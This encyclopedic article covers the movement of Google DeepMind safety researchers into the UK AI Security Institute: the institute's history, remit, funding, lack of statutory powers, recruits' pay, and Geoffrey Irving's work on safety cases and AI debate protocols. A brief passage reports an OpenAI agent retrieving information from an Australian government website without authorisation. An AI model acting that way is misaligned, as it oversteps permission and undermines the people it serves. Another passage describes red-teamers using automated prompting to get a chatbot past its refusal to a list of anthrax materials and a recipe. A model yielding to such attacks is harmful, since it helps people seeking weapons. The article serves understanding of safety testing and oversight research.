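# Movement of Google DeepMind safety researchers into the UK AI Security Institute

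## The AI Security Institute and Google DeepMind: what each does

The AI Security Institute is a research body within the British government that tests the most capable AI models, studies ways to make them safer, and briefs ministers on its findings. Google DeepMind is Google's main AI laboratory and makes the Gemini models, which the institute tests. Both have their headquarters in London. People have moved between the two. The best known is Geoffrey Irving, who led a safety team at DeepMind before becoming the institute's research director and later its chief scientist. How such moves affect public oversight of AI depends largely on the institute's purpose and its power over companies like Google.

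### From taskforce to institute

The institute grew out of a temporary team. In April 2023 Rishi Sunak's government announced a Foundation Model Taskforce with £100 million in initial funding. A foundation model is a large, general-purpose AI system, such as the one behind ChatGPT, on which developers can build many products. The following month Sunak met Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, the heads of three leading AI companies, at 10 Downing Street. In a New York Times profile of the institute that The Indian Express carried in May 2026, Sunak recalled them saying that AI's abilities were accelerating at a pace that surprised even them. The profile dated the institute's origin to that meeting. The taskforce already existed by then, but Hassabis was clearly involved in the discussions from early on. *Our First Year*, an anniversary post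 by Ilott and Leung, the institute's director and chief technology officer, cited his call for governments to take the risks of AI seriously among the warnings of 2023.

By September 2023 the team had become the Frontier AI Taskforce, "frontier" being the field's word for the most capable models of the day. In November, at an international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, Sunak announced its permanent successor, the AI Safety Institute. Ministers set out its purpose in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023). They argued that only a few private organisations were evaluating the most advanced systems, that most of this work was done inside the companies that built them, and that nobody outside could verify the results. They added that tests that touch on national security need sensitive knowledge that only governments hold.

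The Labour government that took office in July 2024 kept the institute, and Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, announced at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025 that it would be renamed the AI Security Institute. In a letter to a Commons committee ten days later, Kyle (2025) wrote that the new name reflected a focus on serious risks with security implications: chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute would not work on bias or freedom of speech. He also set up a team to work with the Home Office on criminal misuse, and told the institute to test models from any country, whether or not anyone can download them.

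In *AI Security Institute*, a written statement of the same day, Kyle (2025) presented all this as a better label for priorities the team had always had. The record only partly supports this. The founding paper covered weapons, cyber-attacks and loss of control, but it also covered "societal impacts", under which the department had listed biased outputs and discrimination as one of four early priorities for testing. The remit narrowed, and the change drew criticism.

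### What the institute does

The institute's core work is evaluating AI models through structured tests of what they can do and how well their protections hold. According to the New York Times profile, staff recently had models from Anthropic and OpenAI attempt a simulated attack on a corporate network, a 32-step task that would usually take a skilled human hacker 20 hours, and found that the models could complete it much faster.

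Much of this is **pre-deployment testing**, in which an outside body examines a model before its release so that the developer can still fix what the testers find. In October 2026, for instance, the institute's scientists were evaluating Gemini 4 Argon, Google's newest model, before Google released it more widely. The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us* reported that the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced this in a speech.

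**Red-teaming** means trying to make a model misbehave to find its weaknesses. The New York Times watched four of the institute's experts try to get a chatbot to give instructions for making anthrax. The chatbot refused a direct request. The experts then ran their own algorithm, which sent it thousands of automated questions and prompts, and its replies eventually included a list of materials and a recipe. Xander Davies, who leads the red team, said the companies receive the results, try to fix the fault and report back. His team had also broken through the safeguards on OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model in about six hours.

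Red-teaming of this kind deals with people who want to misuse a model, while **alignment** means making an AI system reliably pursue what its designers and users intend. In an example from Narayan's speech, an OpenAI agent (a program that carries out tasks with little supervision) obtained information on an Australian government website without authorisation. A well-aligned agent would have stopped where its permission ended. Testing can expose such behaviour, but preventing it is a largely unsolved research problem.

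The AI Security Institute lists alignment among its research areas on its website, next to control, the study of how to keep a system in check even if its aims are somewhat wrong. It also studies how far AI can influence people's views and whether models could carry out AI research or copy themselves without human help. It has more than £15 million in grants for outside researchers. It also publishes some of its tools, including Inspect, its software for running evaluations. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) note in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that several other national safety institutes, including the American one, use Inspect.

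The institute's advice to ministers is harder to see from outside, because it shares much of its work only with certain government agencies and companies. In a rare public example, the AI Security Institute (2026) wrote on 29 November 2026 to Andy Burnham, Prime Minister since that summer, about the growing risks of AI. His office published the letter the next day. According to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*, the institute described itself as "highly uncertain" about the pace of progress, but warned that on the current path AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. Burnham told MPs much the same thing that week. The institute cannot give companies orders, but the Prime Minister listens to its advice.

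It is less clear how much the institute's researchers learn about the companies' inner workings. The institute claims that close collaboration with developers gives it "privileged access" to their approaches. The New York Times reported at about the same time that the institute's researchers receive no information on how the top models are trained and created. Both accounts may be true of different companies or different kinds of information, but outside testers who don't know how a model was trained are limited in what they can conclude about it.

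### Money, staff and place in government

In mid-2026 the institute reported funding of £66 million per financial year, plus priority access to the government's supercomputers. Mint's *AI oversight* (September 2026) put the government's 2025 grant at £240 million, and the New York Times gave a total of £360 million; both figures presumably cover several years. The equivalent American agency gets far less, about $10 million a year. In October 2026, just before the Budget, ministers promised the institute another £120 million, nearly twice its current annual budget (HM Treasury, *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI*, 2026).

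The staff has also grown quickly. The AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024) put the technical team at just over 30 researchers in May 2024. Two years later it had over 100, plus policy and operations staff. (The New York Times reported "roughly 100 employees", which looks like the technical staff alone.) The organisation is small for its task, so a handful of senior appointments can shape its research in a way they could not in a large department.

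Until 2026 the institute was part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and many descriptions still place it there. On 22 July 2026 Burnham divided that department's functions among other departments. Under the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026), responsibility for the institute passes to the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the Prime Minister. The same reorganisation created an AI Taskforce close to the Prime Minister, separate from the taskforces of 2023. In September Jade Leung, until then the institute's chief technology officer, was appointed its vice-chair and security adviser to the new taskforce (Cabinet Office, *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute*, 2026).

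### No power to compel

None of these changes made the institute a regulator. Its 2023 founding paper states that it "is not a regulator and will not determine government regulation", and that it would not certify any system as safe or take responsibility for decisions to release one. No law gave it the right to demand a model for testing, and developers provide their models under voluntary agreements.

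That arrangement proved fragile in the autumn of 2026. In September, Politico reported that the White House had asked American companies to hold back new models from the British testers until American agencies had finished their own review. Cavanaugh and Camilleri count 17 days before access returned. Ministers never confirmed a general loss of access, and The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* named the companies concerned as OpenAI and Anthropic, not Google. Still, the institute could only ask for access to be restored. Narayan lobbied for the reversal, and NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* quoted his guarded answer on how long the new understanding would last: "When you're reliant on someone else's technology, you have to be clear-eyed".

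The legal position was the same at the start of December 2026. On 18 November the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published *Guardrails for growth* (2026), which repeated that the institute is not a regulator and that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access to new models before release. *Guardrails for growth* listed the lack of statutory powers over access among ten gaps in the country's protections. On 30 November Burnham asked AI companies to be transparent and offered them the institute's expertise, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, but he did not announce any power to require transparency. The government has a Cyber Security and Resilience Bill before Parliament, but the duties that Downing Street described in it fall on essential services, data centres and IT providers, and do not cover access to AI models.

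Narayan told Parliament in July that legislation could eventually form part of the government's approach, as eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* reported. The campaign group ControlAI says ministers have already promised to make the institute, now an advisory body, a statutory one, and wants it to become the regulator. According to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*, the committee's MPs instead want a separate regulator with the power to delay or prohibit a release, while the institute goes on supplying the technical evidence. Under their plan, a former DeepMind researcher at the institute would assess Google's models but would not decide whether they could be released.

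### Google DeepMind and the supply of recruits

Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010. Google bought the company in 2014 and merged it with Google Brain, its other large AI research group, in April 2023. The lab mainly builds AI models, but it also employs safety researchers in London and California. They look for ways to supervise AI systems on tasks too difficult for a person to check directly, study what happens inside a model when it produces an answer, and test models for dangerous abilities. Irving's old group, the Scalable Alignment Team, worked on supervision.

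Much of this overlaps with the institute's own list of research areas. The main difference is that safety researchers at the lab examine their employer's products from the inside, and the employer decides whether to release them. The institute's staff see less but have no product to sell. Sunak argued that the institute was needed because "companies can't be left to mark their own homework".

In 2023 the people who knew how to evaluate advanced AI systems worked mainly in the companies, since the government itself complained that most evaluation happened there. A new state body that wanted experienced evaluators and alignment researchers within months could hardly avoid hiring from industry. DeepMind was the large employer of such people in London, so its researchers could change jobs without moving house. The Social Market Foundation's *Assuring growth* (2024) counted the country's "pools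 of world-leading AI safety talent" among its main advantages in the field.

DeepMind was never the institute's only pool of potential recruits. The institute has also hired from the intelligence agencies and universities, and Davies, the head of its red team, is an American who joined after studying at Harvard. Cavanaugh and Camilleri point to a cluster of other British organisations doing similar work, such as Apollo Research and Faculty AI. By May 2024 the institute had also announced an office in San Francisco. DeepMind's location makes it a likely source of recruits, but it doesn't show how many came.

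The institute pays less than AI companies can offer. Below the senior leadership, its maximum salary is £145,000 a year. The New York Times found that many of the institute's staff had turned down packages worth millions of dollars at AI companies, but did not say how many of those offers came from DeepMind. Some of them called the job a "tour of duty", a phrase for a posting that people expect to end.

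## Who moved from DeepMind to the institute, 2023 to 2025

Three people in the public record worked at DeepMind and later took senior posts at the institute: Geoffrey Irving, Christopher Summerfield and Pawan Mudigonda. Irving and Summerfield joined in early 2024, and Mudigonda apparently not until 2026. Other DeepMind researchers may have joined at lower levels, but they can't be counted from the institute's website, which lists only its leaders by name and describes the rest of the technical staff in general terms.

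### Irving before the institute

Irving came to machine learning from physics and geometry. After a doctorate at Stanford he worked on simulation software, partly for the film studios Pixar and Weta Digital. LawZero's *Geoffrey Irving* lists *Ratatouille* and *Up* among his screen credits. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Situational Awareness in Government, with UK AISI Chief Scientist Geoffrey Irving*, he recalled deciding around 2013 that neural networks had started to work and would keep improving. He and a colleague spent a year on a start-up trying to build auto-correct for code. It failed, and in 2015 they joined Google Brain to learn machine learning properly.

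At Google Brain he co-led N2Formal, a team that used neural networks to prove mathematical theorems. He already knew about the safety problem but saw no good way to work on it, so he worked on proof to make software more secure. He then spent two years at OpenAI, where he led the Reflection Team, which worked on language model alignment and the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most kinds of intellectual work. With Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei (now at Anthropic), he proposed debate, a way to supervise AI in which two systems argue and a weaker judge decides. He has not given exact dates for his time at OpenAI, but he told 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with a podcast on AI risk, that he and Amodei were sketching arguments on blackboards there in 2018 or 2019.

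Those arguments were about whether good behaviour carries over as models grow more capable. By Irving's account, Amodei expected that it would, given enough training. Irving doubted it, and his time at DeepMind seems to have confirmed his doubt. He moved there to lead the Scalable Alignment Team, which covered both long-term AGI safety and the safety of current language models. Around 2022, DeepMind researchers had a chatbot, Sparrow, that answered factual questions and was fairly good at avoiding racist remarks. After they also trained it on poetry, it still avoided racism in its factual answers but readily wrote racist poems. His interviewer pointed out that newer models are much better at this. Irving replied that they still make plenty of mistakes and that developers rely too heavily on the improvement.

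### From the lab to the civil service

Ian Hogarth, the technology investor who chairs the institute, announced in *AI Safety Institute* (2024) that Geoffrey Irving was joining. He recalled that in July 2023, when he and an adviser to Michelle Donelan, then technology secretary, were hiring for what was still a taskforce, a candidate told them they might get some good people but perhaps never someone like Irving. Hogarth did not say when he first approached Irving or how many attempts it took to recruit him.

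Irving has said that while he was deciding whether to join, he asked in a meeting what he would work on, since other people were already covering evaluations. Somebody asked him what he thought, so he wrote a long list of topics on the whiteboard and concluded that there was plenty to do. He therefore had some hand in defining the job before he accepted it. After starting, he worked mostly on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

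Irving (2026) gives the dates in *Reflections on AISI*, the post announcing that he would leave the institute. He left DeepMind in December 2023 to become a Research Director and officially started in April 2024. In between, he travelled with family, walked around London and worked on his own mathematical project. Hogarth's announcement came during this gap, on 5 February 2024. UKTN's *AI Safety Institute recruits Google DeepMind researcher* described Irving as "currently" a safety researcher at DeepMind. Irving's own account is probably more reliable, though a notice period could explain the difference.

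Within days of his arrival, colleagues asked him to check the technical wording of the Seoul commitments, voluntary safety promises that Google and other AI companies made at a summit in South Korea that May. He also travelled to Seoul with the British delegation.

It is unclear exactly when Irving was promoted to chief scientist. The AI Security Institute still called him a Research Director in its progress report of 20 May 2024. Its website credits an October 2024 post to "Our Chief Scientist", but that page was edited after February 2025 to explain the institute's change of name, and the title may have been updated too. In a forum profile that was online in April 2025, Irving described himself as Chief Scientist at the UK AI Safety Institute, the old name, so he probably wrote that before the change in February.

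One conflicting page, the AI Safety Institute's *AISI Team*, still listed him as a Research Director in November 2025. It also still used the institute's old name nine months after the change, which suggests that nobody was maintaining it. The promotion therefore most likely happened between late May 2024 and mid-February 2025, and the institute does not appear to have announced it separately.

### Why he moved

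Irving gives the fullest account of his reasons in *Why I joined AISI*, which the institute published in October 2024. He thought safety research was moving too slowly compared with AI itself. Every existing approach still had conceptual or practical milestones to reach before anyone could rely on it, and researchers had known about many of the problems for years. He was hopeful that good solutions would come with enough time, but getting that time would require companies and governments to coordinate on decisions that reduce risk.

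He did not think the labs could easily do this alone. He wrote that most of their staff and leaders mean well but are under constant market pressure to put speed before caution. A month earlier, in TIME's *Geoffrey Irving* (2024), he had said more bluntly that even labs that want to prioritise safety cannot easily do so. So, "in the absence of sufficient progress", he would work on coordination instead.

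He also argued that another senior person would make more difference in technical work close to policy, because it was even shorter of people than other safety work, especially experienced researchers. He asked many people about the choice before deciding, and all but one thought the institute was the better option. He thought more technical safety researchers should go into policy, but that it would be bad if all of them did.

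Irving's remaining reason was more personal. Safety work inside a lab makes AI safer, but it also speeds up AI progress. Irving gave no example; a familiar one is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgments of its answers. He co-wrote early work on the method, which later helped turn language models into products that millions of people use. He had hoped the safety gains would outweigh the acceleration, and he still thought the arguments for this were correct in many cases, but he "found them uneasy to live in day to day". He called it a relief to do work he was confident was good overall.

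He gave these reasons after he moved, in a post on his new employer's website that ends by asking readers to apply. He had made at least the coordination argument at the time of the announcement, when he said in a statement that government needed deep technical ability of its own to coordinate with companies and civil society. None of this suggests that he fell out with DeepMind, and he criticised the labs' circumstances more than the people in them.

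When he left the lab, he thought he was setting aside technical safety research to advise on policy, because he assumed that most of the research he cared about needed a company's models and scale. He later called this "a bad take" in *Reflections on AISI*. Some work does need that access, but he had come to think that the companies' safety teams, partly through groupthink, explore only a narrow range of strategies, and that independent researchers could try others. By August 2026 he was recommending the move to other people. According to Tom Reed, who interviewed him for 80,000 Hours and had once worked with him at the institute, he believes alignment researchers in AI companies face diminishing returns and should consider government or independent nonprofits. Reed's summary goes further than the careful wording of 2024.

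### Summerfield's two employers

On the same day, Hogarth announced Chris Summerfield, Oxford's Professor of Cognitive Neuroscience, as the new head of the institute's work on societal impacts. The only link to DeepMind he mentioned was that Summerfield had "started collaborating with DeepMind when they began as a small start-up". UKTN likewise described the two hires as one DeepMind employee and one Oxford professor.

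"Collaborating" understates Christopher Summerfield's connection to DeepMind, because he held a staff position there. His University of Oxford departmental profile lists "Staff Scientist, Deepmind" among his positions, along with his fellowship of Wadham College. His Penguin Random House biography describes him as working in both neuroscience and AI, and as a Staff Research Scientist at Google DeepMind. "Staff" is a senior grade at technology companies. The biography uses the lab's newer name, so the publisher wrote or revised it after the 2023 merger. He seems to have worked for DeepMind from 2010 until 2023 while keeping his university post.

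His research at the lab included training AI systems to find fair ways of sharing resources and using language models to help people who disagree find common ground. He went on to lead similar work at the institute, where he deals mostly with the social effects of AI, while Irving dealt mostly with catastrophic risks.

Summerfield's exact start date is unclear, but he was involved before the announcement. On 10 January 2024 he was already advertising institute jobs on social media and inviting people to message him for details. Two weeks later he posted another vacancy, for a computational social scientist to study the social and psychological effects of AI. The gap between his DeepMind post and his first work for the institute therefore probably lasted months at most, and may have lasted only days.

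The better count of moves in February 2024 is two, Irving and Summerfield, although the official announcements show only one. Summerfield's case differs from Irving's because he had an academic career throughout and still runs his Oxford laboratory, so he never depended on DeepMind alone for his livelihood.

### The named cases

The other person on record is Mudigonda, whom the AI Security Institute listed by November 2026 as a Research Director and former research scientist at Google DeepMind. He was on the team that built AlphaEvolve, a system in which Gemini models write and repeatedly improve computer programs. He was not on the institute's list of leaders in June 2026, so he probably took the post that summer or autumn. His move falls outside the period up to 2025 unless he first joined earlier in a less visible role.

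| Name | Role at DeepMind | Role at the institute | Dates | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Irving | Led the Scalable Alignment Team | Research Director, then Chief Scientist | Left the lab December 2023; started April 2024 | *Reflections on AISI*; Hogarth |
| Christopher Summerfield | Staff research scientist, alongside his Oxford post | Research Director, societal impacts | At the lab until 2023; announced 5 February 2024 | University of Oxford for the lab post; Hogarth for the appointment |
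| Pawan Mudigonda | Research scientist, AlphaEvolve team | Research Director | Start date not public; listed by November 2026 | AI Security Institute |

For some time, the AI Security Institute said on its website that its technical staff included "senior alumni from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford". A 2024 job advert, reposted by Jobijoba, also included people from start-ups and the British government, and machine learning professors from Oxford and Cambridge. Neither version gives names or numbers. Irving and Summerfield would be enough to make the DeepMind part true, so the description adds no verifiable cases, though it may cover more people than those two. The institute now refers only to experience from leading industry, academic and nonprofit labs.

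### Recruits from elsewhere

In its first weeks, in the summer of 2023, the taskforce hired Yarin Gal of Oxford and David Krueger of Cambridge as its research leaders. By the end of October it had also hired Jade Leung, who had led the governance team at OpenAI, and had announced Rumman Chowdhury of the nonprofit Humane Intelligence as a Research Director. Krueger returned to academic work after six months. Chowdhury's appointment never became permanent, and Hogarth reported in February 2024 that they had agreed to find other ways to work together.

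By May 2024 four people were in charge of research: Irving, Summerfield and Gal as Research Directors, and Leung as chief technology officer. Two of the four had worked for DeepMind and two for OpenAI, counting Irving in both. In November 2026 the institute's website listed two Research Directors, Summerfield and Mudigonda, both former DeepMind researchers. Of the more than 30 technical staff in 2024, only two are known to have worked for DeepMind. DeepMind alumni have been prominent in deciding what the institute studies, but nobody outside the institute can say whether they are common among the staff who carry out the research.

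Hogarth's main performance indicator for the institute at the time was the team's total years of frontier AI experience, which rose from 150 in November 2023 to 168 in January 2024. This measure favoured recruits with long careers in the field. Irving had eight years in machine learning by then, so a recruit like him would account for nearly half of such a rise, while a promising graduate would add very little. Hogarth did not say whether the January total included Irving, who had yet to start.

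The institute's three directors so far, Oliver Ilott, Adam Beaumont and Henry de Zoete, came from government, not from AI companies. Beaumont had been head of AI at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, when the institute made him interim director in the second half of 2025, according to Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director*. He went back to GCHQ in August 2026, according to UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026). His successor, de Zoete, is a technology founder and former adviser on AI to the Prime Minister. The institute has not named Anthropic among the former employers of its senior staff, though Anthropic employs many safety researchers.

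Careers vary more at lower levels of the institute. Alexandra Souly of the red team, for instance, studied at Cambridge and University College London and once worked as a software engineer at Microsoft, according to MATS's *Alexandra Souly (Alex)*. That profile lists no job at any of the leading AI labs.

People who leave DeepMind over safety do not necessarily go to the government. DNA India's *'AI can kill us all'* reported that two members of DeepMind's AGI safety team announced in September 2026 that they had left. Josh Engels had joined METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, after turning down offers from Anthropic and OpenAI. Bilal Chughtai planned to help more people work on catastrophic risk. Both worried, as Irving had, that AI was advancing faster than the means to make it safe, and neither said he was joining the institute.

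### Pay

Irving's account of the move does not mention salary, though he remarks that there are more important things than free lunch. Pay must have been part of the decision for most recruits, and the pay information in the institute's adverts needs some explanation.

AI Security Institute adverts for technical posts quote a base salary and a "technical talent allowance". The institute explains that the allowance is a civil service term for ordinary pay, which staff receive in their monthly salary and can spend as they like. *Research Scientist- Strategic Awareness*, an institute advert reposted by IT Jobs Watch, lists a base salary of £35,720 and a total package of £65,000 to £75,000 for a Level 3 researcher, so the allowance makes up 45 to 52 per cent of the total. Presumably this lets the institute keep to civil service grades while offering pay that a machine learning researcher might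 consider.

The institute's pension contribution is 28.97 per cent, but only of base salary. For the Level 3 researcher that comes to about £10,300 a year, or roughly 14 to 16 per cent of the whole package. That is about half the headline rate, though few private employers pay as much.

AISI's 2025 advert *Research Director* was for the kind of post that Irving and Summerfield had taken. Senior technical staff generally earn from £105,000 up to the institute's usual maximum, according to the advert. The institute would consider paying more for this role and stated no upper limit. It asked for a commitment of at least 12 months and might support secondments from other employers.

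DeepMind's London salaries are not public in the same way, and the closest figure is American. Google DeepMind's *Research Scientist, AI for Secure Code* role has a base salary of $166,000 to $244,000 in the United States, or £128,000 to £188,000 at about $1.30 to the pound. On base pay alone, a senior researcher at the institute might earn as much as someone in the lower part of that range. London salaries also tend to be lower than American ones, which would narrow the gap in base pay. But DeepMind adds a bonus and shares in Google's parent company, and at senior levels these can be worth more than the salary.

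A junior researcher who joins the institute probably takes a small pay cut or none, but someone who had led a team at DeepMind almost certainly took a large one, even if the institute paid above its usual maximum.

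## Alignment research under a former DeepMind team leader, 2024 to 2026

When Geoffrey Irving started at the institute in April 2024, most of its technical work was evaluating models and their safeguards. Two years later it also had teams working on control and alignment, mathematical research on how people might supervise AI systems more capable than themselves, and a fund for outside researchers. Irving contributed to all of these. He had begun the mathematical research before he joined, and two former DeepMind colleagues kept working on it with him afterwards.

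### From evaluations to safety cases

Irving wrote in October 2024 that he was spending most of his time on how to reason from evaluation results to a judgment about whether a model is safe to release, especially for the risk that people lose control of an AI system. An evaluation tests a narrow ability, such as whether a model can find the weak point in a program. Whether the model is safe to release also depends on who will use it, what protections surround it and what the testers failed to try.

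Engineers in safety-critical industries have long written documents called safety cases, which contain a claim, an argument and evidence. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) takes its definition of a safety case from the Ministry of Defence.

Suppose a company wants to release a model that people worry could help an amateur shut down a water company's control systems. The claim would be that releasing the model in this form does not make such an attack much easier. The argument might be that an attack has five stages, that the model fails at the two hardest, and that an amateur could not complete those two alone. The evidence would be test results for those two stages, with a record of how hard the testers tried to get the model to perform well. A critic can then see what to challenge. If someone finds a route that avoids the hard stages, the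 argument fails, even though the test results are still correct. If someone gets the model through a hard stage with better prompting, the evidence fails.

Safety cases based on what a model cannot do will not hold indefinitely, because models improve. Buhl and colleagues follow an earlier paper by Clymer and others, who expected developers to rely next on control (the model could do harm, but monitoring would catch it) and eventually on trustworthiness (it could do harm but would not). Institute researchers have published sketches of safety cases for the early stages, including one for a model too weak to carry out cyber-attacks and one for control. Each sketch outlines the argument a developer would have to make, with the missing evidence marked.

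Irving started a Safety Case Team shortly after he arrived. The institute later split it into several teams because, as he explained in *Reflections on AISI*, the work differs too much from one risk to another. Companies already have safeguards against people who want help with biological weapons, so the institute can try to break them. When it began its research on control, no developer had control measures in place, so the researchers had to invent defences and then attack them. OpenAI and Anthropic have since deployed monitors as control measures. There was even less to test in alignment, and people disagreed about whether the threat was real. Irving at first spent about 80 per cent of his time on safety cases and the rest on general advice. By the end he was spending about 20 per cent on alignment and the rest advising most of the institute's research teams.

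Some safety specialists doubt that the institute has adopted the safety case method properly. *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, a critique from March 2026, objects that AI safety cases mostly justify a system after its developers have built it. In established practice, engineers use the safety case throughout a system's life, starting with the design, to find hazards and remove them. This is a fair criticism of the published sketches, which take a finished or hypothetical model as given. The institute has no say in how companies design their models, so it is less clear what it could do about the problem. The companies could write safety cases from the start, and Google DeepMind committed in 2025 to producing them for future systems that cross certain capability thresholds.

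### An idea older than the institute

Trustworthiness is the hardest of these claims to support, because someone has to judge whether the system behaves well, and the system may know more than the judge. Irving described to The Cognitive Revolution a board game program he wrote as a student. He kept beating it as he let it look further ahead. Then he added a couple more turns, and it beat him every time. He thinks supervision of AI could fail in a similar way, working well until the systems can reason beyond what their supervisors understand.

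When Irving joined OpenAI, Paul Christiano was working on a scheme called amplification. A person who cannot answer a hard question may be able to split it into easier ones, and split those again, until each is simple enough to answer. The full tree of questions is far too large to write out, so the AI learns to answer while expanding only part of it. Irving liked the idea but thought some questions would need very deep trees. If two AI systems argued over the answer, each would have a reason to steer towards the part of the tree where the other was wrong, and a person could judge after a much shorter exchange.

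*AI safety via debate* (2018), by Irving, Christiano and Amodei, showed that in theory a judge with limited computing power, watching two ideal debaters, could settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory but possibly a very long time. The only experiment used MNIST, a standard collection of images of handwritten digits, and the three researchers wrote that debate in ordinary language was still only a proposal.

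Progress was then slow for several years. Irving and Amanda Askell published a call for social scientists to join the field, because debate depends on how people judge arguments, and Beth Barnes ran experiments at OpenAI in which people debated each other. Irving told The Cognitive Revolution that he had failed to get such work started at DeepMind and considered those years lost. The admission is odd because he led a DeepMind team devoted to supervision, and it bears on how much he could have done by staying.

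### One disputed step in a million

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) addressed a weakness of the original debate proposal, under which the honest debater might need an impossible amount of computation to make its case. All three researchers worked at DeepMind, and the paper is dated 27 November 2023, shortly before Irving left. Its motivating example is an AI that drafts long contracts, where one misplaced comma can cost millions but having lawyers read every line of every training draft would be too expensive.

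A simpler task illustrates their solution. Two AI systems, conventionally called Alice and Bob, examine a company's million invoices. Alice claims that the company spent £61,304,200 on travel and writes out her working as a running total, with one line per invoice. Bob disputes the answer and points to line 620,417, where the previous total was £48,210,300, the invoice was for £1,250, and Alice wrote a new total of £48,215,550. The judge reads those three numbers, sees that the total should be £48,211,550, and rules for Bob.

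If Alice's final total is wrong, there must be a first line where the running total goes wrong, and Bob can find it by redoing the sums. If all her lines are right, any line he picks will pass the check. The judge never needs to know the correct total. Some lines may also need human judgement, such as whether a dinner in Paris counts as travel, and the judge then settles that one question. Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that, under suitable assumptions, the number of human judgements stays fixed however long the computation is. Checking all million lines at a minute each would take a person about eight working years.

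In *Debate is efficient with your time* (February 2026), Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues calculated how little the judge has to read. When each step is a single logical operation on two earlier results, Bob needs about 20 bits to identify one step in a million, because 2 to the power of 20 is slightly more than a million. The judge reads those bits and three more, for the disputed result and its two inputs, making about 23 in all. For a billion steps the total would be about 33. They also showed that the judge can read similarly little for any problem that debate can efficiently decide.

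The 2023 method is limited, as its inventors acknowledged, because Alice still has to write out every step in a form that a person could check. For a large piece of software, she would have to document how and why every part works. Other theorists have asked whether Bob is needed. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) develops protocols with one AI and no opponent for computations that rely on outside judgement, where the classical theorems about checking a single system do not hold. Such protocols would remove the need to train two systems against each other, but they are still theoretical.

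### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

In recursive debate, Alice states only the main steps of her argument. Bob disputes one, she breaks that step into smaller ones, and the process repeats. Suppose Alice has written some software, and Bob says that one function gives the wrong result. Alice traces what the function does, and Bob disputes a line of her trace that relies on a library of existing code. After another exchange, they are arguing about which version of the library the company has installed, and a person can look that up without understanding the rest.

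Barnes's human debaters found they could cheat by steering the argument into territory so confusing that nobody could tell where it went wrong, and sometimes the judge sided with them. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem. In the standard example, Alice claims that a certain enormous number is prime, when it is the product of two large primes. She splits all the smaller numbers above one into ranges and says that none of the ranges contains a factor. Bob knows she is wrong, because a quick test can show that a number is not prime without revealing its factors. To win, though, he has to say which range contains a factor, and finding the factors of such a number is so hard that some encryption relies on it. Alice doesn't know where the factor is either, so neither of them can answer the smaller questions, even though both can test whether the number is prime.

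Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues replied in June 2025, when Irving was at the institute, with *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*. Alice, the prover, breaks her argument into smaller claims, and Bob, the estimator, gives each one a probability of being true instead of having to find the false one. Alice then picks a claim whose probability she thinks is wrong and says whether it is too high or too low. They repeat this on the claim she picked, and in the last round a person's judgement replaces Bob's estimate. Alice earns a reward only if she gets the direction of the error right, and the reward depends on the size of the error.

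Suppose a dishonest Alice makes ten claims, one of which is false, and neither she nor Bob can tell which. Bob says that each is 90 per cent likely to be true. Whichever claim she picks is probably true, so his estimate is off by only 10 percentage points and she gains very little. If she does the same in the next round, his error shrinks to about one point. Hiding the flaw no longer helps her, because she has to know where Bob is wrong to benefit from it. An honest Alice does know, and because the rewards grow each round, she can recover whatever she lost to a dishonest Bob early on.

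The guarantee for an honest Alice depends on an assumption called stability, which is that small doubts about the parts of an argument do not add up to a large doubt about the whole. An argument has stability ρ if, whenever each part is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρ times ε. For example, if two thirds of studies support a drug, a quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to remove the majority, so ρ is 4 for the claim that most studies support it. An argument with a hundred steps that must all hold is much more fragile, with a ρ of 100, because a 1 per cent doubt about each step could in the worst case make it certain to fail.

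If an honest Alice can only offer a fragile argument, the protocol tends to reject it even though it is true, but Bob can still beat a dishonest Alice who offers one. The assumption therefore limits how useful the method is without removing its protection against false arguments. Engineers and lawyers often use long chains of reasoning in which every step matters, so the restriction could exclude many questions people would want to settle this way.

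Another obstacle is the amount of work Bob has to do. The proof allows him a number of calls to Alice's abilities that includes the factor 2^(3q), where q is the number of claims in each round. This factor is 512 for three claims and about a billion for ten, as in the example above. The proof gives only an upper limit, and a real system might need far fewer calls, but the guarantee is only practical when Alice makes a few claims at a time.

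The first version of the main theorem was also wrong. It defined stability using the probability of each claim given the others, when it needed the probability of each claim alone. Lijie Chen of Berkeley and Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun of the University of Texas at Austin found and repaired the error, and are now co-authors. The corrected version is dated 23 July 2026. Irving had already told The Cognitive Revolution that the result had a flaw and that the problem was still unsolved.

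### A safety case that depends on debate

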